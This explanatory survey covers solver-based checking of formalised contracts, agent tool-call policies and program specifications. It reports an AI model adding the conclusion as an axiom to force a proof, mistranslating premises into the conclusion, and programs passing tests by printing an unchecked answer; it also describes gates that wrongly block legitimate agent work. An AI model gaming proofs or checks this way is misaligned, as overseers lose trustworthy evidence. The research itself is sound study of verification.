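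The remedy is to have a short program state the conclusion instead of the model. The program can translate UNSAT into "the clause guarantees this", and the model can add an explanation underneath. The program needs a record of whether the solver tested the statement or its negation. Huang and Deng used only yes-or-no questions about logical formulas. A contract check also has to report "neutral", meaning the clause doesn't settle the question, and a careless retelling could easily turn that into "no".

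### Is translation worth the trouble?

The contract results support the objection that translating a text into logic adds expense and a source of error for no benefit if a model often does better by reading the text and answering directly. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in tasks with no legal ambiguity. Six models planned meetings and trips and solved logic puzzles, either directly or by writing a program to find the answer. Writing a program gave worse results in 15 of 24 combinations of model and task.

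In the paper's error analysis, 95% of the errors in meaning that the researchers examined for the model Qwen3 were constraints that the program included but got wrong. For example, a model treated the start of a time slot as its end. In their conclusion, the researchers instead blame missing constraints and faulty logic. Error messages helped the models fix most programs that crashed or found no plan, but couldn't help with programs that ran and produced a wrong plan.

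Supporters of translation expect it to have an advantage on large problems, because the number of formulas grows only in proportion to the length of the text, while the number of possible solutions grows far faster. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) reviews research showing that direct solving gets sharply worse as problems grow. But translation also got worse in the 2025 comparison. For 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task in that part of the study, the success rate on the fifth of problems with the most constraints was less than half the rate on the fifth with the fewest.

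A better argument for translation is that it leaves a record. If a direct answer is wrong, the user has only the model's explanation, which may not describe how the model reached it. With formulas, as in Amazon's service, a person can find the faulty rule and correct it for every later case. The corrected rule must match the text, though. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) describes a system for financial law that, when the solver returns SAT for a known violation, regenerates its constraints until the solver returns the expected UNSAT. This may uncover a real mistake, but it can also produce constraints that give the right verdict for the wrong reason, and in a new case nobody knows which verdict to expect.

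A program can also give an answer without checking it. In a follow-up with newer models, *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined what models wrote before producing a program. In 85% of 2,000 cases, the model had already started solving the problem itself. Most of the programs then worked out the answer afresh, but 9% took some or all of it from the model's earlier reasoning, and some of those only printed it. The programs that only printed the answer passed the test whenever it was right, although they had checked nothing. When it was wrong, they all failed, whereas 32% of the programs that did their own search were correct.

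Replacing the names, times and places with placeholders until the program ran removed 97% of this premature solving without reducing accuracy. Extracting a policy before any case exists should have a similar effect, since the model can't write down an answer to a question it hasn't seen.

The ranking of the methods will probably change with better models. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, and even Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model in the contract study, is no longer among the strongest. Some of Sonnet's code had errors at first, but none was still unusable after up to three rounds of correction, which suggests that unusable code is a temporary problem. The low translation scores in the 2025 comparison may also be temporary. But the disagreement among human readers doesn't depend on any model, and a better translation would still depend on whether the purpose of disclosure must be one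 that the agreement names. A roundtrip can't settle this, because an assumption missing from the clause will be missing from both formulas.

Wang and colleagues propose giving that decision to a lawyer. When the solver returns neutral, the system would find the smallest set of assumptions that would change the verdict and present them to the lawyer to accept or reject. In the purpose example, the lawyer would decide whether the parties may disclose information only for purposes named in the agreement. This is a narrower task than reviewing the whole translation. Acar and Goldweber similarly express the ambiguous middle ground in cloud rules as a formula.

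Nobody has tested the proposal on contracts yet, and the solver can't carry it out alone. The smallest assumption that makes a statement follow is often the statement itself, which would leave the lawyer with the original question. A person or another language model therefore has to give the solver a list of plausible assumptions to choose from, and the list may omit the one that matters.

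## Tool-use rules for AI agents: defects in extracted constraints

A lawyer can overrule a solver's verdict on a contract before anybody acts on it. Usually nobody has that chance when extracted rules control an AI agent, such as a customer-service agent that cancels flights and issues refunds by calling software tools. The company translates its policy into rules once, and a program called a gate then uses them to allow or block each tool call. If the cancellation rule contains a mistake, the gate repeats it for every customer whose case triggers it.

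Researchers often test such gates on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which one language model plays a customer and another plays the agent. Each domain, such as an airline or an online shop, has a written policy, a set of tools and a database.

### A solver that checks every call

*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) describes a gate that uses the solver Z3 to check an agent's tool calls in the airline domain, which has 13 tools and a 1,242-word policy. For each tool, an expert lists the variables the solver needs and a condition for the call, such as *may cancel*. When the agent plans a call, a language model reads the conversation and fills in the variables. Z3 then checks whether the policy, the facts and *may cancel* can all be true together. The gate allows the call if Z3 returns SAT and blocks it if UNSAT. After a blocked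 call, the agent receives the unsatisfiable core as an explanation and can revise its plan up to three times.

Translating the policy took four attempts. A language model that wrote SMT-LIB directly made syntax errors and used undefined symbols. Returning Z3's error messages to the model fixed the syntax, but the resulting 50 to 60 lines left out many essential constraints. Amazon's Automated Reasoning service produced about 600 lines that covered around 95% of the policy, according to a model judge, but many of the rules were still too weak.

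The cancellation rule shows the problem. The policy lets customers cancel if they booked within the last 24 hours, if the airline cancelled the flight, if they are flying business class or if their insurance covers the reason. For the first of these grounds, the service produced a rule of this form:

booked within 24 hours → may cancel

This formula doesn't restrict older bookings. For a three-day-old economy ticket without insurance, the solver is free to set *may cancel* to true, so it returns SAT and the gate allows the cancellation. A human reader understands that the listed grounds are the only ones, but the rules have to include that explicitly:

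may cancel → (booked within 24 hours or airline cancelled or business class or insurance covers the reason)

The gap would do less harm when the service checks claims, which is its usual job. The service would assign the label Satisfiable, not Valid, to the claim that the customer with the three-day-old ticket may cancel. A gate could apply the same test and allow a call only if the rules and facts entail *may cancel*. This gate would block that cancellation and any call for which a necessary fact is missing, but contradictory rules would let every call through. Winston and colleagues didn't test this version.

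For the final translation, the researchers gave the service extra instructions and corrected the formulas by hand. They found some of the weak rules by running the benchmark, so they measured the gate on tasks they had already used to improve it.

The agent, which ran on GPT-4.1, attempted each of the 50 tasks four times. Without the gate, about half of its calls that changed the database were invalid. The gate reduced this share to 29%, but the agent also made fewer correct changes. It completed about as many tasks with the gate as without it, and did so more consistently. Compared with the success rate for a single attempt, the rate for succeeding on all four attempts was 26% lower with the gate and 40% lower without it.

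These figures don't show how many of the remaining invalid calls were caused by errors in the rules. A language model extracted the facts for each call, and a wrong booking date can produce a wrong verdict even when the rule is correct. Some invalid calls may also have broken no rule, for example if the agent booked a permitted flight that the customer didn't want. Winston and colleagues conclude that someone has to check by hand that the formulas are complete.

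### Rules that could never work

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, counted the defects in extracted rules. Their gate doesn't use a solver. Each rule consists of a condition, the tools it covers and the policy sentence it came from. People write the possible conditions in advance, such as "the user has confirmed" or "the ticket is basic economy", and a language model with 26 billion parameters matches policy sentences to conditions and tools. The compiler runs this extraction five times, checks every candidate rule with simple programs and takes a majority vote. The table shows what happened to the candidates in two domains:

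| Outcome | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from five runs | 79 | 53 |
| Rule blocks the tools that would satisfy it (repaired) | 0 | 4 |
| Rule requires confirmation for read-only tools (repaired) | 5 | 0 |
| Condition needs information the tool doesn't receive | 8 | 1 |
| No tool could ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| Rule covers all tools and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Too few votes | 3 | 1 |
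| Duplicates merged | 42 | 45 |
| Final rules | 10 | 5 |

Structural defects affected 29 airline candidates (36.7%) and seven retail candidates (13.2%). Most of the candidates removed to reach the final 10 airline and five retail rules were duplicates from the five runs.

The most damaging defect came from an instruction in the retail policy to authenticate the customer at the beginning of the conversation. The extractor turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the customer. But the agent can only authenticate a customer with one of two lookup tools, which search by email or by name and zip code. The rule blocked those too, so the agent could never have used any tool. The compiler has a table of the tools that can satisfy each condition, so it detected the deadlock and removed the two lookup tools from the rule.

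The extractor wrote authentication rules for the airline domain, which has no authentication tool. Nothing could satisfy those rules, so the compiler rejected them. The compiler also narrowed a confirmation rule that covered eight airline tools for lookups and calculations. Under the original rule, the agent would have needed the customer's approval just to check a flight's status.

Some rules depended on information that the tool did not receive. For example, the extractor attached a clause about insurance to the tool that changes flights, which had no input for insurance. The most common defect in the airline domain was a rule that covered all tools. When Yu and colleagues switched off the check for such rules, a rule about compensation eligibility restricted new bookings and customer lookups.

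The compiler also checks for rules that require incompatible states for the same tool, such as an order that is both pending and delivered. It also checks for tools that the extractor made up, but it rejected no candidates for this reason.

A much stronger extractor made some of the same mistakes. When Yu and colleagues had a frontier model compile the airline policy, six of its 91 candidate rules needed information that the tool doesn't receive. Another required authentication for every airline tool and would have blocked every call.

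### What votes and conflict checks can find

The majority vote removed only three airline candidates and one retail candidate. To test each check, Yu and colleagues ran the extractor again and switched off one check at a time on the same candidates. Without the deadlock check, the authentication rule that blocks its own tools passed the vote and entered the final retail set, so at least three of the five runs must have produced it. Without the vote, each set gained one rule, and all the rules could still work. With every check off, eight of 14 airline rules and three of five retail rules could never have worked.

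Simple programs caught many of the errors that recurred from run to run, because these errors conflicted with a list of tools and their inputs that doesn't depend on the language model.

A basic solver check would not have caught the deadlock. The authentication rule is satisfiable because it holds whenever the agent has already authenticated the customer, but no permitted sequence of calls leads to that state. To find such errors, a solver needs formulas that describe the order of events. *MANTRA* (2026) uses such formulas for tool-using agents, giving each step in a sequence its own constraints. Z3 then searches sequences up to a fixed length for conflicts between a model of the tools and a set of compliance checks, both derived from the same procedural manual.

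The NOMOS compiler checks for deadlocks only within a single rule. When Yu and colleagues wrote two rules that each block the tool the other needs, the gate loaded both without a warning.

Other systems look for contradictions between rules. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026), a language model writes rules in the access-control language Cedar, and a program returns them for revision if they conflict. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) offers an optional solver check for rules that require and forbid the same thing in overlapping situations. The paper describes this as a check for contradictions rather than ambiguity, and its experiments don't measure the check's effect. In *PolicyLLM*, from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Z3 validates decision graphs extracted from a policy. The system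 had the best recall (0.72) and precision (0.77) of ten methods on a test of policy compliance, but it still missed more than a quarter of what it should have found. The abstract doesn't separate Z3's contribution from the rest of the system's.

A contradiction check will often miss the recurring errors that Datla and colleagues list, including dropped qualifiers and confusion between "may", "should" and "shall". If an extractor turns a duty into a recommendation, the rules become easier to satisfy together, so a solver is even less likely to return UNSAT.

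### Rules that work but differ from the policy

Datla and colleagues also compared the extracted rules with rules that people wrote from the same texts, which included the EU's AI Act and the US health privacy rule HIPAA. Their system found a rule for 55% to 76% of the relevant passages, depending on the document. The content of the rules matched much less well, with an average similarity of 0.24 to 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the fields of the extracted rules and those of the human-written ones.

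That average probably makes the rules look worse than they are, because it includes descriptive fields such as the type of data. But in a separate test with GPT-5-mini, the fields that decide what a rule allows had similarities of only 0.54 for requirements and 0.44 for conditions. Having a model judge and repair the rules raised the average for both models in that test, but with GPT-4o-mini, the similarity of the requirements fell from 0.40 to 0.27. A repair can evidently make a record more complete while making its most important part less similar to the text.

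Yu and colleagues measured the consequences for tool calls directly by checking the agent's calls against separate sets of hand-written rules, 16 for the airline domain and 11 for retail. Among calls that change the database, the gate reduced the share that broke a rule from 66.3% to 2.6% in airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. The starting rates depend heavily on how one unclear clause is read. If a customer's "yes" can cover several announced changes, they drop to 36.8% in airline and 13.6% in retail.

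Most of the 40 violations that remained in retail did not come from structural defects. In 26 cases, the compiler had produced no rule for the clause, such as the requirement that a refund go to the original payment method or a gift card. Another 13 came from a rule weaker than its clause. The policy requires confirmation before any action that updates the database, but the compiled rule left out the tool that changes a customer's address. Nine violations were calls to that tool, and the other four were later changes to an order that reused the customer's confirmation of an earlier change. The rule passes every structural check because it names real tools and a condition that the customer can satisfy.

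If a clause is missing from both the compiled and the hand-written rules, a call that breaks it is not counted as a violation. This happened in the first version of the retail test, when the hand-written set had nine rules and the gate's violation rate appeared to be 3.3%. Another language model then reviewed a sample of 160 calls from the two domains, and its objections exposed two gaps in the hand-written set. Filling them raised the measured rate to 6.9%.

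The hand-written rules also shared an error with the compiled ones. The airline policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, but it lets customers upgrade the cabin if they keep the same flights. Both rule sets block every use of the flight-change tool for basic economy tickets, including upgrades. When Yu and colleagues replayed conversations recorded without the gate, the hand-written rules refused all 228 calls that the compiled airline rules refused. At least four of these refusals were wrong, but because the rule sets agreed, the errors came to light only when a model judge compared the calls with the full policy. The human author had worked independently and still made the same mistake as the extractor, just as programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment had made the same mistakes as one another.

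A formal proof about the gate doesn't remove this problem. In *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafted τ²-bench rules in Lean and people corrected them. A theorem guarantees that the gate allows a call only if it satisfies the rules, and in tests with five agent models, no call that the rules forbid went through. Yet a model judge that also considered requirements outside the Lean rules found violations in 5.6% of conversations, compared with 9.7% without the gate. The 5.6% is only a rough figure, because the judge makes mistakes and was one of the five models tested. But Sankar and colleagues limit the guarantee to the reviewed rules, which cover only the part of the policy that a gate can enforce.

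### Replaying past conversations

Yu and colleagues use recorded conversations to look for rules that block legitimate work. They take conversations in which the agent completed its task without a gate, and count how many of the calls each rule would have refused. If a rule would have refused at least 90% of the calls to a tool, the system issues a warning.

This test caught a serious mistake in a third domain, telecom. The policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The extractor produced a rule that forbids payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is when the agent should send them. The rule passed every structural check, but on replay it blocked 47 of 49 payment requests from successful conversations. The same condition covered the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it blocked none of 44 calls, so the right repair was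 to remove only the payment tool from the rule.

This was the only defect the replay found, and Yu and colleagues chose the 90% threshold with this case in mind, so the result doesn't show how often the method succeeds. A high refusal rate can also be harmless. The airline's confirmation rule refused five of six bookings in successful conversations, mostly because the agent had made several changes after a single "yes". A live agent can ask again, and the airline agent completed more tasks with the gate than without it. The faulty basic economy rule, however, stayed below the threshold, even though every call it refused in successful conversations was an attempt to change only the cabin.

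Replay, like the list of blocked actions in Amazon's Greenlight, is much less useful for finding rules that permit too much than rules that block too much. It would not have flagged the confirmation rule that left out address changes. Successful conversations can also include calls that should not have been allowed. Of the 239 successful retail conversations without the gate, 52 contained a violation of the hand-written rules.

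Testing whether a rule is too weak requires calls that are known to be forbidden. Yu and colleagues used their hand-written rules to identify such calls in the recordings, and the compiled rules blocked 97.4% of them in the airline domain and 80.5% in retail. But this test depends on hand-written rules, and a company that already has a complete set doesn't need an extractor.

### An upper limit on what the rules permit

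*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to look for excessive permissions without a finished set of correct rules. Before a language model writes an access policy in Cedar, the system builds two kinds of limits from the requirements. A floor contains requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling marks the most it may allow. A person or another language model approves these limits one sentence at a time.

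In one example, a musician lets band members and a producer download tracks, except for tracks under embargo. The ceiling on what the policy may permit therefore excludes embargoed tracks. If the finished policy omits the embargo, the solver finds a request that the policy permits but the ceiling excludes, and the language model has to tighten the policy. The solver checks all possible requests, including those that never occurred in past conversations.

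On 200 tasks with a known correct policy, the system's policy was equivalent to the correct one in 89.0% of cases, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly.

The ceiling can still contain the same mistake as the policy. Suppose the vocabulary records that a user has the role "band member" but not which band they belong to. Members of any band could then download the album. The floors, the ceiling and the policy would all use this vocabulary, so the solver would find no difference between them. Vatsa and colleagues point out that no later check can catch this error, so the reviewer has to notice it when approving the vocabulary.

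## Program verification: proofs against specifications that say too little

AutoCedar's ceiling works like a program's specification in that it sets a limit, and a solver searches for anything that goes beyond it. Programmers used this method long before language models could write code. *Specification and Verification* (Barnett, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2011) describes Spec#, which adds contracts to C# and tries to prove that the code satisfies them. In newer systems, a language model often writes both the code and the contract, so the proof may check one part of the model's output against another.

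### How a verifier uses the solver

A contract has two main parts. The precondition describes the inputs that the program has to handle, and the postcondition describes what its output must be like. The verifier turns the code into a formula that relates input to output and sends the solver this query:

precondition and code and not postcondition

UNSAT means that no permitted input leads to an output that breaks the postcondition. Suppose a program computes y = x + 1, and its postcondition requires y > 0 whenever x ≥ 0. The solver looks for an x with x ≥ 0, y = x + 1 and y ≤ 0 and finds none, so the program passes. Loops need more work because the verifier must use separate queries to prove that some statement stays true on every pass.

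This is the entailment test from the meal policy, with the code in place of the policy and the postcondition in place of the claim. Here is a sorting program in Dafny, a language whose verifier uses Z3:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{ b := []; }
```

The second line is the postcondition, which requires that no number in the output be larger than one that comes after it. The third line returns an empty list whatever the input is. Dafny accepts the program because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. To rule this out, the contract must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

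A postcondition that is too weak is dangerous because the query contains its negation, whereas a precondition is dangerous when it is too strong. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for verified code, gives an example of a precondition written by a language model that excludes valid inputs. It requires a number k to be smaller than the number of distinct elements in a list, although k may also equal it. A proof that relies on this precondition would leave the excluded inputs unchecked.

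### What "verified" counted in 14,470 attempts

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that a single verification rate mixes up three separate properties, which they call surfaces:

- **Surface A:** the verifier accepts the program.
- **Surface B:** the proof refers to the specification.
- **Surface C:** the specification captures what the user wanted.

To measure the gap between A and B, they rebuilt a 2025 system that has a language model write Dafny programs and then converts them to Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of programming exercises, ten times per exercise. The last two columns give shares of the accepted programs:

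| Exercises | Accepted by Dafny | Any postcondition | Postcondition that names part of a specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% |

The paper's main result is the roughly fortyfold gap between the first column and the last. The last column counts programs with at least one postcondition that mentions a function or predicate defined in the specification, which is different from counting meaningful proofs. A program fails this test if its only postcondition is a useful one such as *result = 2 × x*, but passes if a postcondition uses a named predicate that is always true. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge that failing the test doesn't prove a specification vacuous.

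In the middle column, about nine in ten accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved only basic properties, such as that the program terminates. This is probably because of the prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues copied from the original system. The prompt's example has no postcondition, only tests that Dafny assumes to be true during verification and checks when the program runs.

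On HumanEval, 94.2% of the accepted programs without a postcondition still passed the tests, compared with 80.2% of those with one. This may only be because the model wrote postconditions for harder exercises. Either way, the evidence that the programs were correct came from the tests rather than the proofs.

Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that rejects any component whose postcondition doesn't refer to the specification. On two sets of Rust exercises, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) still failed hidden tests. A weak specification is one possible cause. If the task is to find the largest number in a list, for example, a predicate called *MaxCorrect* might require only that the result not be negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would then pass verification. Errors in the tests or in converting the code to Rust could also explain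 some of the failures.

A more direct check turns the postcondition into a small program and runs it on right and wrong outputs to see whether it accepts only the right ones. In the second set of exercises, 1,316 programs had passed both the proof and the hidden tests, but only 535 (40.7%) also passed a series of checks that included this one and a comparison of preconditions. Most of the others probably had a faulty specification, since their code had passed the hidden tests.

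Even a benchmark's reference specifications can be wrong. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI systems to help audit CLEVER, a benchmark for verified code in Lean, and found arguably erroneous specifications in 80 of its 161 entries.

Sometimes a language model also translates the program into a formal model, and that translation can be wrong too. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), a post for the company Runtime Verification, describes a test in which Claude had to model Etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol to keep its copies consistent. Claude produced essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper. That model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

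### Do models bend a translation to get a proof?

Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it is supposed to prove. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) looked for this behaviour in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. They gave the models 303 logic problems, each with premises and a conclusion in English, and asked them to write the premises as axioms in Lean and then prove or disprove the conclusion. Under their definition, a model games the task if an unfaithful translation yields a proof that a faithful one would not have allowed.

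Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming when the models wrote the translation and the proof together. Lean accepted 87% to 99% of the outputs, and when the models were free to choose their answer, 94% to 98% of their definite answers were right. Kim and colleagues then told the models to prove each conclusion true and, in a separate run, to prove it false. The models usually reported failure rather than force a proof in the wrong direction.

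A hint that a literal translation might not be enough seems to have increased the share of wrong answers that came from unfaithful translations. Claude Opus 4.5, the judge, found unfaithful translations behind 17 of 49 wrong answers with the hint and 12 of 75 without it. These numbers are small, and the judge is unreliable. A manual check of 50 cases found six errors it had missed.

The results changed when Kim and colleagues split the task in two. The model first wrote the axioms, then received them back with instructions to complete the proof without changing them. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases they analysed, the conclusion itself was an axiom, which makes the proof trivial. This tended to happen after earlier proof attempts had failed. The design may have encouraged it, since the model could not correct the axioms.

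DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated the premises. In one problem, a premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. No premise established that a country that wins the most medals in the host city also wins the most at the Games. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a claim about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion, although its reasoning included the observation that this would make the theorem trivial. GPT-5 translated the same premise correctly, failed to find a proof and added the conclusion as an axiom, but still answered "Uncertain".

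A policy checker can guard against GPT-5's behaviour with ordinary software that compares the rules before and after each query. This wouldn't catch DeepSeek-R1's mistake, because the first version of the axioms was already wrong.

### Vacuity checks

Tolmach and Klaus describe a false statement that became provable when translated. The original claimed that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51, although the correct value is 45. A model trained for formalisation declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise is impossible and, as with contradictory policy rules, any conclusion follows from it.

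Hardware engineers ran into similar problems when they began to verify chip designs automatically. A typical property is that every request eventually receives an acknowledgement, which a design satisfies vacuously if no request ever occurs. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) cites experience from IBM, where typically 20% of formulas were trivially valid in the first verification runs, and every such case pointed to a real problem in the design, its environment or the specification.

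A vacuity check replaces part of a property and reruns the verification to see whether that part affects the result. For example, if the property is "every request receives an acknowledgement", replacing "receives an acknowledgement" with "false" turns it into "no request ever occurs". If the design also passes this version, it passed the original only because no requests occur, and the result is not evidence that it acknowledges them.

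The same check exposes the sorting program that returns an empty list. Replacing `b[i] <= b[j]` with "false" makes the postcondition require that the list have fewer than two elements. The program still passes, so the ordering condition had no effect. But the check would not flag an equally useless program that returns the list 1, 2 for every input, because its output satisfies the original postcondition and fails the altered one, as the output of a correct sorting program would.

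Altering the program instead of the specification can expose a weak specification. For example, a sorting specification is too weak if the verifier accepts both a real sorting program and one that always returns 1, 2. This only works if somebody thinks of a suitable alteration.

For a policy, a solver can test whether deleting a rule would change which cases the policy allows. Suppose the extractor adds a zero to the approval rule in the meal policy:

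(amount > 500 and not client) → approved

amount ≤ 200

An unapproved $150 meal without a client now passes, although the policy forbids it. To check the approval rule, the solver looks for a meal that breaks it but satisfies the cap:

amount ≤ 200 and amount > 500 and not client and not approved

The answer is UNSAT, which means the approval rule excludes nothing that the cap doesn't already exclude. That is a good reason to compare the rule with the text. With the correct figure of $50, the solver would find a case such as an unapproved $70 meal without a client, and the rule would pass.

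The check can show that a rule has no effect, but not that a rule's effect is correct. If the extractor had written $150 instead of $50, the rule would still pass, because deleting it would affect meals between $150 and $200. The policy model would then wrongly allow an unapproved $100 meal without a client. The check can also miss an absent rule or exception, since there is nothing to delete.

Some vacuous rules are also harmless. If a handbook states the same cap twice, deleting either copy changes nothing. *Vacuity in practice* (Ben-David, Copty and colleagues) notes that engineers don't regard every vacuity in real designs as a problem. That seems to conflict with IBM's experience, but later definitions of vacuity cover more cases than the early ones. Commercial hardware tools now routinely check for vacuity, but *Bounded Loops* (2026) finds no equivalent for the hand-written checks that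 control AI agents.

### A limit on faithful translation

A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it is supposed to confirm. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a true statement about a polynomial and a proof that factorised the polynomial incorrectly. When asked to write this proof in Lean, ChatGPT produced a correct one with the right factors. Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. One estimate in the written proof needs four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. The theorem is proved, as Bastounis and colleagues accept, but they object that the Lean proof doesn't confirm every step of the written argument.

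They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is "harder than any computational problem". Their example is a text that defines n as the smallest number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers. If no such number exists, the definition refers to nothing, and they hold that a faithful translator should refuse to translate it. They prove that no program can decide for every equation of this kind whether n exists, even if it could always tell whether another program will eventually stop. More elaborate definitions make the question harder without limit, so the whole family of questions lies above every finite level of a standard scale of difficulty. This is what they mean by "any computational problem". The theorem assumes a translator that always answers and is right about every such definition. It doesn't rule out one that sometimes abstains, or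 one that works only on texts where these questions are easy. For example, an expense policy compares amounts with fixed limits, and a solver can determine whether any amount satisfies them.

Ambiguity in such texts is usually simpler. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a language model translated each of 64 requirements for a dialysis machine five times, and a solver compared the results. The system flagged 12 requirements as ambiguous. Two requirements set thresholds for flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", so it is unclear which one applies at exactly 200. After the system used the solver's findings to clarify the wording, all five translations of every requirement agreed. An engineer still has to confirm that the clarified text assigns 200 to the right range.
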